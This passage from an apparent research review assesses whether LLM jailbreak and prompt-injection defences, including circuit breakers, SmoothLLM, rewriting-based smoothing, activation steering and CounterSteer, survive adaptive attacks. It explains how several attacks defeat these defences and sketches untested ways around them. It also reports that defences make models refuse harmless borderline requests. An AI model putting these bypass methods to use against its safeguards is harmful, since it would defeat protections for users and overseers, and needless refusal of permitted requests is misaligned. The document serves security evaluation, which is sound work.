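The models kept nearly all their ability on standard benchmarks. On 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, Llama-3's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

Zou and colleagues also tested a Mistral model that other researchers had trained against GCG. GCG succeeded against it 7.8% of the time, slightly less often than against circuit breakers, but PAIR succeeded 59.9% of the time. This supports their argument that training against one attack protects poorly against others. However, they chose the settings for their own method using static attacks, and their gradient attacks had the usual goal of making the model begin its reply by agreeing, which is a poor goal against a defence designed to act after the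 model has agreed.

### The embedding-space attack, repaired

A language model first turns each token into a vector, called an embedding. GCG can only use the vectors of real tokens, but an embedding-space attack uses the gradient to set vectors to any values. In models of this size a vector has 4,096 entries, so an attacker who adds 20 vectors can adjust more than 80,000 numbers.

An attacker with that much freedom should nearly always succeed. Twenty minutes of training small additions to the weights is unlikely to have removed the model's knowledge of harmful subjects, so some inputs probably still elicit it. A success rate of 10% or 16% suggests that the search failed to find them. This matches one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed for image classifiers, that an attack fails even with no limit on distortion.

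Two more of the original results suggest that the embedding-space attack was weak. It failed on about a fifth of the requests even against the undefended Llama-3, and on the defended Mistral it did worse than PAIR, which needs no access to the model's internals.

Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler repaired the attack in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024). They worked in the original code with the same evaluation script, so differences in the benchmark or the judge cannot explain their results. They changed the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, because a gradient search can stall or overshoot when its steps don't suit the loss. They also changed the starting point, which limits the solutions the search can reach. These two changes raised the ASR to 57.2% and 51.7% on the two models.

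Schwinn and Geisler then sampled several outputs for each request. With a single output, a request counts as blocked if that output happens to be incoherent, even if the next would have been a full answer. With several outputs per request, the attack succeeded on 100% of requests for both models. They had considered restarting the whole attack from different random points, but sampling more outputs took less compute and was enough.

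This last step gives the attacker more chances to succeed, so 57.2% and 51.7% are the fairer figures to compare with the original 15.7% and 9.6%. It also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, so Schwinn and Geisler read a random sample of 20 outputs. They found one that the judge had wrongly labelled harmful, although other outputs for the same request were harmful. Among 20 outputs that the judge had labelled harmless, three were harmful. The judge's errors therefore probably did not inflate the attack's success rate.

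Schwinn and Geisler caution that this kind of access is unrealistic for closed models, whose customers can send only text. Zou and colleagues had also called the embedding-space attack "unrealistically strong". People who have the weights have little need for it. The result matters because it refutes a published robustness figure and shows that the models could still produce harmful answers, although it doesn't show whether anyone could elicit them with text prompts alone.

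### The Confirm Labs re-test

The research group Confirm Labs posted *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (2024) a few days after the models were released. The group examined attacks made of real text, and also found that the defence raised the refusal rate on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words or ideas, from 4% to 38.5%.

This figure is far from the 6.2% on WildChat, but the two are compatible because few real users write prompts like those in OR-Bench. When readers of the post asked about the gap, Confirm Labs ran a sample of WildChat requests and got results similar to the original ones. Confirm Labs argued in the discussion that prompts like those in OR-Bench are still the relevant ones, because they lie near the line between what a model should answer and what it should refuse. For example, the defended model refused to help someone with Covid who asked for treatment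 "without breaking the law".

The refusal rate affects how to read the ASR, because the easiest way to lower a model's ASR is to make it refuse more requests in general. That is unlikely to fully explain the lower ASR with circuit breakers. The Mistral model trained against GCG refused 10.6% of the WildChat requests, compared with 3.4% for Mistral with circuit breakers, yet far more attacks succeeded against it. One reader also pointed out that the defended Llama-3 detects harmful requests that contain no suspicious words, and harmful requests in French.

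Confirm Labs then ran a gradient search that targeted the first step of the answer itself, rather than an opening in which the model agrees to help. This worked, and Confirm Labs called it a "moderate" vulnerability. A commenter objected that Confirm Labs had tuned and evaluated the target on the same single request. The commenter added that someone has to write a plausible target for each request, and that developers could easily train against such targets. The commenter would consider it a very strong result for the defence if circuit breakers made an attacker run GCG four times as often for each success, with hand-picked targets.

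Confirm Labs replied that the target had been easy to find, since it was only the fourth they tried. They doubted that training against other targets would be easy, because there are many possible openings and they had seen no model that resisted them all. Another participant thought single cases do count, since a robustness claim is about the worst case.

However, the original paper reported a rate, which a single success can't refute. The objection is therefore right about what the experiment measured, though a larger experiment later confirmed that the choice of target matters.

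Confirm Labs also tried an attack guided by activations. The attacker first makes a more harmful version of the model, then searches for a prompt that gives the original model similar activations. Finding the prompt requires the model's weights, but the prompt is ordinary text that could be typed into a chat window. Confirm Labs reports that this broke the model easily, even when the prompt had to be fluent, but its summary gives no success rate.

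### A better objective for GCG

Geisler returned to circuit breakers with other colleagues the following year. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) argue that the fixed agreeing reply is a flawed goal for any jailbreak search. In one example, GCG found a suffix that gave the chosen opening a probability above 60%, but the rest of the model's reply was harmless. The opening is also not adapted to the harmful replies that a particular model is likely to give.

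Geisler and colleagues instead maximise the probability that the reply is harmful. If *R*(*y*) is a judge's score for reply *y*, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful, the goal is the average score over all the replies the model might give to input *x*. An attacker can't compute a gradient through the random choice of words in a reply, but a standard result from reinforcement learning, known as REINFORCE, avoids the need to:

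∇ E[*R*(*y*)] = E[*R*(*y*) ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*)].

The right-hand side needs only sampled replies, their scores and the gradient of their log-probabilities, which GCG already computes for its fixed target. At each step the attack gathers up to four replies: a seed supplied in advance, the model's most likely reply, a random reply and the best harmful reply found so far. It compares each reply's score with the average of the others. If three replies score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the first is 0.75 above the average of the other two, so the search tries to make it more likely. The second and third are 0.3 and 0.45 below the averages they are compared with, so the search tries to make them less likely. If the model starts to give an unexpected kind of harmful reply, the search can target that instead of the seed.

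Geisler and colleagues kept the rest of GCG unchanged and attacked Llama-3 with and without circuit breakers, using 200 HarmBench requests. They also tried target openings made by AdvPrefix, which looks for openings suited to a particular model.

| Goal of the search | Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard opening | 35% | 2% |
| Fixed opening from AdvPrefix | 70% | 14% |
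| REINFORCE, standard opening as seed | 73% | 23% |
| REINFORCE, AdvPrefix opening as seed | 81% | 48% |

The 2% closely matches the 2.5% that Zou and colleagues reported for GCG. Their measurement was sound, but it depended on a target that suited the defence. Changing only the target raised the rate from 2% to 14%, which supports Confirm Labs with a much larger sample. The result also partly supports the commenter, because 14% is still low.

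The study's abstract gives a larger rise, from 2% to 50%, but these two figures come from different sets of requests. The 50% comes from a run seeded with harmful replies from successful attacks on the ordinary Llama-3, and it covers only the requests on which those attacks had succeeded. The same restriction applies to the study's 46% for replies cut off at 128 tokens instead of 512. The rise from 2% to 23% is safer to quote because it uses the same requests throughout. The 48% with AdvPrefix seeds isn't restricted in this way either, and it shows that the attack can succeed on nearly half the requests without replies from an earlier jailbreak.

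### What survives of the claim

The defended model does better than the ordinary one against every attack in the last table, but its advantage shrinks as the attacks improve. Circuit breakers cut the success rate of standard GCG by a factor of about 17, and that of the strongest version by only 1.7. A developer who saw only the first row would expect about ten times as much protection as the last row shows.

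The stronger attack takes a modest amount of computing time. On one high-end graphics processor, a step of ordinary GCG took Geisler and colleagues about 1.3 seconds, and a step of their REINFORCE version took between 2.6 and 13.2 seconds. At those speeds, 500 steps take about 11 minutes with GCG and between 22 and 110 minutes with REINFORCE. Even at the slowest speed, a success rate of 48% means fewer than four processor-hours per success, compared with a little over two for the undefended model. Making the AdvPrefix openings adds a few minutes per request. The total is small for somebody who wants a single answer, but substantial for somebody who wants thousands.

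Successful attacks may also give the attacker less useful replies. Geisler and colleagues note that the defended model often starts to stutter late in its replies, and a judge may count a reply as harmful even if it breaks off before the useful part. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025), which proposes a successor to circuit breakers, also credits them with lowering the quality of successful attacks and stopping a wide range of attacks made through the prompt.

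The defence also seems to slow down attackers who keep trying. Best-of-N jailbreaking sends random variations of a prompt until one works, and its success rate rises predictably with the number of attempts. A defence that only lowered the starting point of this curve would multiply the attempts needed by a fixed factor. John Hughes, who helped develop the attack, wrote that circuit breakers also change the curve's slope "a bit" compared with plain Llama-3, though he called this only "some evidence". Their effect may therefore not be limited to a fixed factor.

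Some later descriptions of circuit breakers still sound like the original paper. *JPU* (2026), which proposes another defence, lists them among existing methods as a general protection against "diverse attack vectors". Gray Swan, the company where Zou and several of his co-authors worked, calls them "the first adversarially robust alignment technique" in its research overview, *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field*. For the two published models, the re-tests support only a narrower claim, that the method strongly resists prompts written without it in mind and gives some protection against a white-box search designed to produce harmful replies.

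Even the narrower claim may not hold for black-box attackers who adapt. Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers with an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. An attacker may not need such a model. The Crescendo jailbreak starts with an innocent conversation and moves towards the harmful request over several messages. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that it is highly effective even against circuit breakers. This does not contradict Zou and colleagues, who limited their claim to single-turn conversations, but chatbot users can send more than one message, and Crescendo requires neither the model's weights nor a graphics processor.

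## Do smoothing defences hold when the attacker plans for the randomness?

A smoothing defence runs the model on randomly altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote over the responses. It doesn't change the model's weights, as circuit breakers do. An attacker can't know the random changes in advance, but can look for a prompt that still works after most of them.

### How SmoothLLM works

*SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) builds on the observation that GCG suffixes are fragile. On the open models Vicuna and Llama-2, these suffixes succeeded for 98% and 51% of harmful requests. Randomly changing a tenth of a suffix's characters could bring the rate below 1%. An ordinary question usually stays readable with a few typing errors, so random errors might stop attacks without much harm to other users.

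SmoothLLM handles each prompt in four steps:

1. It makes *N* copies of the prompt, typically 20 or fewer.
2. In each copy it changes a share *q* of the characters at random. It can insert new characters, replace scattered ones ("swap") or replace an unbroken run of them ("patch"). The changes can fall anywhere, because the defence doesn't know whether the prompt contains a suffix.
3. The model answers every copy, and a judge marks each answer as jailbroken or safe.
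4. If more than half the answers are jailbroken, the defence returns one of those. Otherwise it returns one of the safe answers, picked at random.

Suppose the defence makes five copies and the attack survives on each with probability *p*. The attacker needs at least three jailbroken answers, and the chance of getting them is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

With *p* at 0.2, the three terms are 0.0512, 0.0064 and 0.0003, so the attack wins the vote about 5.8% of the time. With *p* at 0.8, it wins about 94.2% of the time. With ten copies, these figures become 0.6% and 96.7%. Adding copies therefore strengthens the defence only against attacks that fail on most copies, and weakens it against attacks that usually survive.

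### The guarantee

Robey and colleagues prove a formula for the probability that SmoothLLM blocks an attack. It rests on an assumption they call *k*-instability, which is that the suffix fails if at least *k* of its characters have changed and works if fewer have. Let α be the probability that the random changes alter at least *k* characters of the suffix. The attack then fails on any one copy with probability α, and the defence succeeds with probability

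Σ C(*N*, *t*) α^*t* (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*), summed from *t* = *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*.

The result varies enormously with *k*. Robey and colleagues use a typical prompt of 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix, and an alphabet of 100 characters. If the defence swaps 5% of the characters, which is eight of them, their formula gives these values:

| *k* | Attack fails on one copy | Defence succeeds with ten copies |
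|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 51% | 66% |
| 8 | 0.9% | under 0.1% |

The defender chooses *N* and *q*, but *k* depends on the attack. Robey and colleagues describe *k*-instability as a simplifying assumption and support it with their measurements of GCG suffixes. GCG optimised those suffixes against a model that received them unaltered, so the measurements show only how fragile a suffix is when nobody has tried to make it robust.

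### The original tests

SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1%. For some of the main results, Robey and colleagues tried a range of values for the number of copies (*N*) and the percentage of characters changed (*q*), then reported the best combination. This makes the defence look slightly better than it would in use, because an operator has to choose the settings before seeing the attack. The defence also made the models less accurate. With *N* = 20 and *q* = 5%, Llama-2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with patch changes and to 64.3% with swaps.

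Fluent jailbreaks survived SmoothLLM much better than suffixes did. PAIR, in which a language model writes and revises the prompts, had an average success rate of 53% across four undefended models and 21% with SmoothLLM. GCG's average on the same benchmark fell from 24% to under 1%. On Vicuna, PAIR's rate fell only from 82% to 47%. A persuasive story is still persuasive with 5% of its letters wrong, so there may be no small *k* that breaks it.

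Robey and colleagues also attacked SmoothLLM adaptively. They couldn't run GCG on the defence directly, because GCG needs a gradient and SmoothLLM's vote has none. They considered averaging the loss over altered copies of the prompt, but changing characters also changes how a text divides into tokens, so the copies differ in length and their gradients can't be matched position by position. They therefore ran GCG on a differentiable stand-in, which replaces random tokens in the suffix instead of random characters in the prompt, and tested the resulting suffixes on the real defence. These were no stronger than ordinary GCG suffixes.

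This is weak evidence for the defence, because the search optimised the suffixes for a different kind of randomness from the one used to test them. One wrong character can break a familiar token into several unfamiliar ones, which is quite different from replacing one token with another. Athalye and colleagues had already found that attacks on image classifiers become much weaker if they use an approximation in place of the real defence throughout.

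The mismatch in length was also less of an obstacle than it seemed. It prevents an attacker from averaging gradients, but losses can still be averaged because each is a single number, however long the text is. GCG uses gradients only to shortlist token swaps, so an attacker could have taken the shortlist from the stand-in and scored the swaps on copies altered exactly as SmoothLLM alters them. "SMOOTHLLM" contains a proposition that GCG cannot adaptively attack the defence because the defence is not differentiable, but this holds only for unmodified GCG.

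An attacker could also target the judge inside the defence. In the GCG tests, the judge was a list of refusal phrases, and any answer without one counted as jailbroken. Robey and colleagues noticed that heavily altered prompts often led the model to reply that the question made no sense, which the judge wrongly counted as a jailbreak. It would be worse if a model gave harmful help in an answer that also contained a listed phrase, because the vote would count that answer as safe and the defence could return it. An evaluation that used the same list would make the same mistake. For PAIR, Robey and colleagues used a different judge, the safety classifier Llama Guard, but whoever deploys the defence has to choose a judge before knowing which attack is coming.

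### An attack that plans for the randomness

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, attacked SmoothLLM with a prompt that is harder to disrupt. It contains a few examples of a model granting harmful requests, followed by the attacker's own request, and exploits language models' tendency to continue a pattern. The attacker needs the model's chat format, which is public for open models, and the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, but not its gradients.

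A random search chooses the examples from a pool of about 500. At each step it tries eight variations of the prompt, each with one example swapped, and keeps the best if it improves on the previous prompt. To attack SmoothLLM, Zheng and colleagues score each variation by applying several random perturbations to it and adding up the losses. Attacks on image defences average over randomness in the same way, but they use the gradient, which this search does not. A full search of 128 steps tries 1,024 variations. Even with ten perturbations for each, that would take about 10,000 runs of the model, compared with 256,000 for a standard GCG suffix.

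Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 50 harmful requests and three random restarts. SmoothLLM changed 20% of the characters, a high setting. The table gives the success rates according to Llama Guard.

| Examples in the prompt | No defence | Insert | Swap | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, chosen by search | 58% | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| Four, chosen by search | 96% | 56% | 76% | 66% |
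| Eight, chosen at random | 38% | 50% | 70% | 44% |
| Eight, chosen by search | 96% | 88% | 90% | 86% |

SmoothLLM works well against the attack with two examples but hardly at all against the one with eight. In the third row, the attack succeeds more often with the defence than without it. With only 50 requests, the gap for patch changes could be chance, but the gap for swaps is too large to be. Perhaps the random errors make a request harder to recognise as harmful but leave the pattern of the examples intact.

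The measured success rate also depends on the judge here. With two examples and swap changes, it was 90% when judged by a list of refusal phrases and 4% when judged by Llama Guard. Much of the difference probably comes from confused answers of the kind Robey and colleagues described. With eight examples, the two judges give similar rates, so the high rates in the last row are not an artefact of the choice of judge.

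The attack defeats the assumption behind the guarantee because it doesn't depend on any small part of the prompt. GCG tunes the tokens of a suffix to work together, so damaging a few can ruin the whole suffix. Here, eight examples in ordinary language all convey the same pattern, so errors in some leave the others readable. If there is a *k* for this attack, it may therefore exceed the number of characters the defence changes. The defender could change more characters, but at some point harmless prompts would become unreadable too.

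Scoring over several perturbations also helps by selecting prompts that still work after random changes. In an invented example, one candidate prompt gets a harmful answer 95% of the time unaltered but only 10% of the time after random changes, while a second gets one 70% of the time unaltered and 65% after changes. A search that scored only unaltered prompts would keep the first, which wins a majority vote across five altered copies less than 1% of the time. A search that scored altered copies would keep the second, which wins about 76% of the time.

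It is harder to tell how much of the result comes from this scoring, because the table compares examples chosen by the adapted search with examples chosen at random. The improvement from 44% to 86% for patch changes therefore combines the benefit of searching at all with the benefit of searching over perturbations. The results against SmoothLLM also come from a single small model released in 2023, but they are enough to refute the idea that jailbreaks in general are fragile.

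They also weaken the argument that attacking takes much more work than defending. Robey and colleagues pointed out that GCG took 90 minutes or more to produce a suffix, while SmoothLLM needed about four seconds to stop it. They called for research into attacks that randomised defences could not stop with so little computation. Against Llama-2 without SmoothLLM, the attack with eight examples needed 88 queries on average. Scoring over perturbations multiplies that number, but the attack probably still takes far less work than GCG.

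### Rewriting the prompt instead of damaging it

If random typos don't affect a fluent jailbreak, a defence might reword the prompt instead. SemanticSmooth (2024), whose team included Robey and Wong, keeps the copies and the vote but alters each copy with an operation such as paraphrasing, summarising or translating. One version picks the operation at random, and another uses a small trained network, called a policy, to pick one suited to the prompt.

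*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It first makes random changes to the characters or words in each copy of the request, which are meant to break the attack. It then repairs each copy with one of seven rewriting operations modelled on SemanticSmooth's, so that the model has normal text to read. The model answers the repaired copies, and a majority vote decides whether to accept the request.

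The repair greatly reduces the loss of accuracy for ordinary users. On an instruction-following benchmark, Lin and colleagues measured 38.1% accuracy for undefended Vicuna, 19.8% with SmoothLLM, 35.4% with the policy version of SemanticSmooth and 36.7% with the policy version of their own method. The repair does need more computing time, since ten copies take 7.7 seconds instead of 0.7.

The static tests used attacks prepared on the undefended model and then run on the defended one. These included PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, a more recent attack that combines several jailbreak strategies. The adaptive test ran PAIR directly against the defended model. The table shows attack success rates against the policy version.

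| Attack | Defence | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static PAIR | None | 98% | 12% | 32% | 56% |
| Static PAIR | Disrupt-and-Rectify | 20% | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Adaptive PAIR | Disrupt-and-Rectify | 22% | 2% | 12% | 16% |
| Static AutoDAN-Turbo | None | 80% | 31% | 60% | 64% |
| Static AutoDAN-Turbo | Disrupt-and-Rectify | 38% | 1% | 38% | 31% |

The method beats its predecessors in the adaptive test. PAIR succeeded 60% of the time against SmoothLLM on Vicuna, 28% against the policy version of SemanticSmooth, and 22% against this method. Both later defences are real improvements over SmoothLLM, but the difference between them is small.

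### Is PAIR a sufficient adaptive test?

The only attack Lin and colleagues adapted was PAIR because, they write, only black-box methods can adaptively attack a defence that is not differentiable. They are partly right, since nobody can compute an exact gradient through a random edit, a paraphrase and a vote, and a gradient from a stand-in might be poor. But that doesn't make PAIR the best available attack, and in their own results it wasn't. On three of the four models, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded more often without adaptation than PAIR did with it, and on Qwen2.5 it succeeded more than three times as often.

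PAIR is also adaptive only in the weaker sense, because the test as described uses no knowledge of the copies, the rewriting or the vote. That may be why adaptation raised its success rate by at most four percentage points.

An attacker who knows the design has better options, none of which requires a differentiable defence. The search by Zheng and colleagues needs only a loss for each altered copy. Against Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing, the attacker could damage and repair each candidate several times, as the defence does, and keep the candidates that work on most of the repaired copies. Each perturbation would then take two model runs instead of one, which is feasible. The attacker would have access to Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, since anyone can download them. The trained-attacker and search methods of Nasr and colleagues would also apply, because they need only the system's responses.

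An attacker could also exploit the last step of the defence. If the vote accepts the request, the system answers what Lin and colleagues call the original question, not one of the rewritten copies. A deployed system receives only the whole prompt and can't separate the question from the jailbreak around it, so it would presumably answer the prompt as the attacker wrote it. An attacker could look for a prompt that becomes harmless when summarised or paraphrased but still works in its original form. The rewriting would then help the attack pass the vote. It is an open question whether such prompts are easy to find, but a test designed for this defence would include a search for them, while PAIR would find them only by luck.

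Testing only against PAIR is therefore not justified as a test of the worst case. The results do support the narrower conclusion that the defence greatly reduces PAIR's success, even when PAIR can see the defended system's answers.

### What the certificates cover

A certificate is a mathematical proof that a defence holds against every attack of a stated kind. Lin and colleagues offer a guarantee for smoothing defences in general. It drops SmoothLLM's threshold *k* and works directly with α, the probability that the model refuses a single altered copy. To block an attack with probability at least 1 − ε, it is enough that

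α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2*N*).

For a target of 95%, the formula requires an α of at least 0.89 with ten copies and 0.62 with a hundred. With five copies it requires an α above 1, so it can't guarantee 95% at all. The same is true of the two-copy setting that Lin and colleagues suggest where speed matters. They call the bound tight, but the exact sum that Robey and colleagues use shows that an α of about 0.7 is enough for 95% with ten copies.

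The larger difficulty is that α, like *k*, depends on the attack. A defender can measure it for known jailbreaks, but a new jailbreak has its own α, and the theorem gives no lower limit for it. To get one, Lin and colleagues assume that α rises by at least *L* for each unit of disruption. They call *L* a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant sets a maximum rate of change, and their argument needs a minimum. The inequality is therefore an additional assumption that every attack is fragile, much like *k*-instability. They also argue that the repair step helps because it changes the prompt further, but a paraphrase can change most of the words and keep the meaning that makes a fluent jailbreak work.

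Randomised smoothing for image classifiers, the method that inspired SmoothLLM, gives a stronger guarantee. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote. The proof covers every alteration below a certain size, including those designed to survive the noise, but not larger ones. The method needs hundreds or thousands of copies of each image.

For language models, Erase-and-Check comes closer to this. It removes tokens from a prompt and runs a safety filter on the shortened versions. If an attacker has added a suffix no longer than a set limit, one of those versions is the request without the suffix. The defence then blocks the prompt as long as the filter recognises that request as harmful, no matter how well the attacker has optimised the suffix.

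But the proof covers only added tokens, up to the limit, and depends on the filter. It doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, static GCG suffixes failed completely against Erase-and-Check on Vicuna and Llama-2 but succeeded 10.3% of the time on Qwen2.5. Static, fluent jailbreaks from AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded between 14% and 40% of the time across the four models. Erase-and-Check also cut Vicuna's instruction-following accuracy to 19.3%, about half the undefended figure.

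## How well have steering and other activation-based defences been tested?

Steering changes the model's activations directly, so it needs only one run of the model, unlike smoothing. Most steering defences against jailbreaks use a refusal direction, the direction in which the activations of refused prompts differ from those of answered prompts.

### How a refusal direction works

To find the direction, researchers run the model on both kinds of prompt and record the activations *h* at one layer, usually at the prompt's last token. They then subtract one average from the other:

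*r* = mean of *h* over refused prompts − mean of *h* over answered prompts.

Averaging removes most of what varies from prompt to prompt, such as the topic, and keeps what separates the two groups. At run time, the defence adds a multiple λ of the direction *r* to the activation *h* at chosen layers, giving *h*′ = *h* + λ*r*.

If the activations of refused prompts average (3, 1) and those of answered prompts average (1, 1), the direction *r* is the difference, (2, 0). A jailbreak prompt with activation (1.2, 1.5) is close to the answered prompts. Adding 0.8*r* moves it to (2.8, 1.5), close to the refused ones. The later layers compute the reply from this shifted activation, so the model is more likely to refuse.

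*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) summarises earlier work by Arditi and colleagues on the refusal direction in 13 open chat models. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless prompts, and removing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones. GCG suffixes also turned out to work by suppressing the direction.

Adding the direction to every prompt is effective against jailbreaks but makes the model much less useful. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried this on Llama-3.1-8B in *AlphaSteer*, and the model refused every jailbreak from seven families. But it answered only 4% of the questions in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 92.4%. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 81% to 65%.

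### AlphaSteer's null-space constraint

AlphaSteer makes the added vector depend on the prompt. It computes *h*′ = *h* + λΔ*h*, where Δ is a matrix that should turn harmless activations into zero and malicious ones into the refusal direction.

Sheng and colleagues collect about 14,000 activations from the harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix *H*. The matrix *P* projects onto the null space of *H*, which contains the vectors at right angles to all of these columns, so *PH* = 0. The method sets Δ = *WP*, so Δ*H* = 0 for any *W*. It then fits *W* by least squares to bring *WPh* close to *r* for 2,000 malicious prompts. The whole calculation took 90 seconds.

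Suppose activations have two dimensions and all harmless ones lie on the first axis, at points such as (2, 0) and (5, 0). The projection keeps only the second coordinate, and Δ can turn an activation (*a*, *b*) into *b* times the refusal direction *r*. Harmless prompts then get no steering because their *b* is 0, while a jailbreak at (3, 1) gets the full *r*.

In practice the constraint holds only approximately. Thousands of varied prompts use almost every direction at least slightly, so Sheng and colleagues treat the 60% of directions that harmless prompts use least as if they were unused. With this approximation, the average defence success rate (the share of jailbreaks that fail) on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 48% to 92% in their tests, and the model still answered 91.2% of XSTest prompts.

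*Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results for AlphaSteer when trained on another model, Mistral-7B. With GCG as the only jailbreak family in the training data, GCG attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time, but attacks from five other families averaged 32.3%. Training on all six families reduced the average to 5.9%, but the model then wrongly refused 25.6% of harmless borderline questions from OR-Bench, compared with 1.7% without steering. This is not a neutral re-test, because Chen and colleagues were proposing a rival method and Sheng and colleagues had trained on a broader mix of attacks. Still, weakness on unfamiliar attacks is unsurprising, because least squares fits Δ only to the malicious prompts it is given.

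### Attacking the steered model and the steering itself

Sheng and colleagues also tested AlphaSteer against GCG with full access to the steering, so the search could compute its loss on the steered model. They ran it for 200 steps on three versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Defence success was 57.5% for the plain model, 79.5% with simple steering and 95.5% with AlphaSteer.

These figures show that AlphaSteer makes a short GCG search less effective. They are weak evidence about a stronger attacker, because the search was shorter than the usual 500 steps and failed on more than half the requests even with no defence. In the static tests, GCG had left defence success at 58% for the plain model and 97% for AlphaSteer, so full access to the steering gained the attacker almost nothing. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the complex geometry that the steering creates, but a search that stopped too early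 would give the same result.

The attack's loss also had no term for evading the steering. In the two-dimensional example, an attacker would want a harmful prompt whose activation lies on the first axis, which Δ maps to zero. Anyone who knows Δ can add the length of Δ*h* to the loss as a penalty, as in the joint objective for detectors. It is an open question whether such prompts exist and still get harmful answers.

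Chen and colleagues tried an attack of this kind on their own defence. Their method trains a small network *f* that gives refused activations high values and other activations low ones. The model then moves each activation several steps along the gradient of *f*, so the direction and strength of the steering depend on the activation. To prepare for unfamiliar jailbreaks, the training alternates between finding changes that turn refused activations into jailbroken ones and that *f* corrects poorly, and adjusting *f* to correct them. It also keeps the gradient close to zero for harmless prompts.

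They ran two adaptive versions of GCG on Mistral-7B, one of the three models in the study. Both versions had access to the steered model. The standard version searched for suffixes that make a harmful reply likely despite the steering. The steering-aware version also lowered the size of the gradient of *f*, to find places where the steering is weak.

| Test on Mistral-7B | Attack success |
|---|---|
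| No defence | 63.34% |
| Defence, static GCG | 7.10% |
| Defence, adaptive GCG | 12.55% |
| Defence, adaptive and steering-aware GCG | 15.54% |

The percentages come from StrongREJECT, a model that grades how harmful a reply is, so they appear to be average scores, not shares of requests. The strongest attack scored more than twice as high as the static one, but the defence still kept it about three quarters below the undefended score.

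The final losses, 0.96 for the standard attack and 0.82 for the steering-aware attack, suggest that the standard attack could have done better. The extra term in the steering-aware attack's loss can't be negative, so that attack must have made the harmful reply more likely on average, even though the standard attack optimised for nothing else. A better search might raise both results. The steering-aware attack also gave its two goals equal weight, and a different weighting might work better. Both attacks search only for suffixes, so fluent prompts adapted to the defence remain untested.

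### CounterSteer against increasingly well-informed attackers

Steering can also be used against prompt injection. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) looks for a direction that makes a model treat text as an instruction, and subtracts it from everything the model reads through its tools, such as emails and web pages. The subtraction is always on, so there is no detector to fool.

Russinovich finds the direction by again taking a difference of means, between paired episodes that differ only in whether the model followed an embedded instruction. A candidate direction must also make the model follow fewer injections when subtracted and more when added. This check rejected a direction that was good for detecting attacks but useless for stopping them. The direction separated held-out attacks cleanly, but attack success was 30% with or without steering.

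On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against models that use tools, CounterSteer reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against the open model gpt-oss-20b from 47.5% to 7.9%. The model kept 94.4% of its performance on ordinary tasks. Russinovich then ran several attacks on the same model, assuming the attacker knows the method, the model and the data used to find the direction.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Without defence | With CounterSteer |
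|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of texts that won in a human competition | Nothing about the defence | 128 of 2,052 | 0 of 2,052 |
| AutoDojo, six rounds of rewriting | The defended system's behaviour | 67.3% | 17.5% |
| Search over 24 wordings to change a detail of an action | The defended system's output | 18 of 18 | 13 of 18 |
| GCG through a rebuilt copy of the direction | Weights and the published method | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
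| GCG through the real direction | Weights, exact direction and strength | 26 of 52 (plain injection) | 2 of 52 |

The third row shows the main weakness, which Russinovich calls parameter manipulation. The model takes the action its user wanted, but with a detail supplied by the attacker, such as a different recipient. Single attempts succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 71% without the defence, but an attacker with 24 attempts usually succeeded. The same kind of search made the model take a completely different action in only 3 of 18 cases.

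The injections that worked best were worded as bland corrections, while Russinovich had found the steering direction using injections that claim authority. Another direction might not solve the problem. He trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to predict whether the model would follow an injection. They did no better than chance on the injected text but predicted well at the point where the model wrote the altered detail. The model typically quotes the injected sentence in its reasoning before adopting it. When he also steered the model while it wrote its reply, 11 of 18 cases still got through. He recommends combining CounterSteer with a separate check on where the details of an action come from.

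The same weakness casts doubt on the gradient attacks. Russinovich's gradient attacks on parameter manipulation never did better than a plain injection, while a search over 24 ordinary sentences succeeded in most cases. Athalye and colleagues, writing about image classifiers, listed a black-box attack beating a white-box one as a warning sign. Russinovich attributes the failure to how he built the gradient attack and doesn't count it as proof of robustness. The 2 successes out of 52 come from a similar suffix search, so they probably underestimate what an attacker with the exact direction could do. Even without that problem, 2 out of 52 is consistent with a true success rate of up to 13%.

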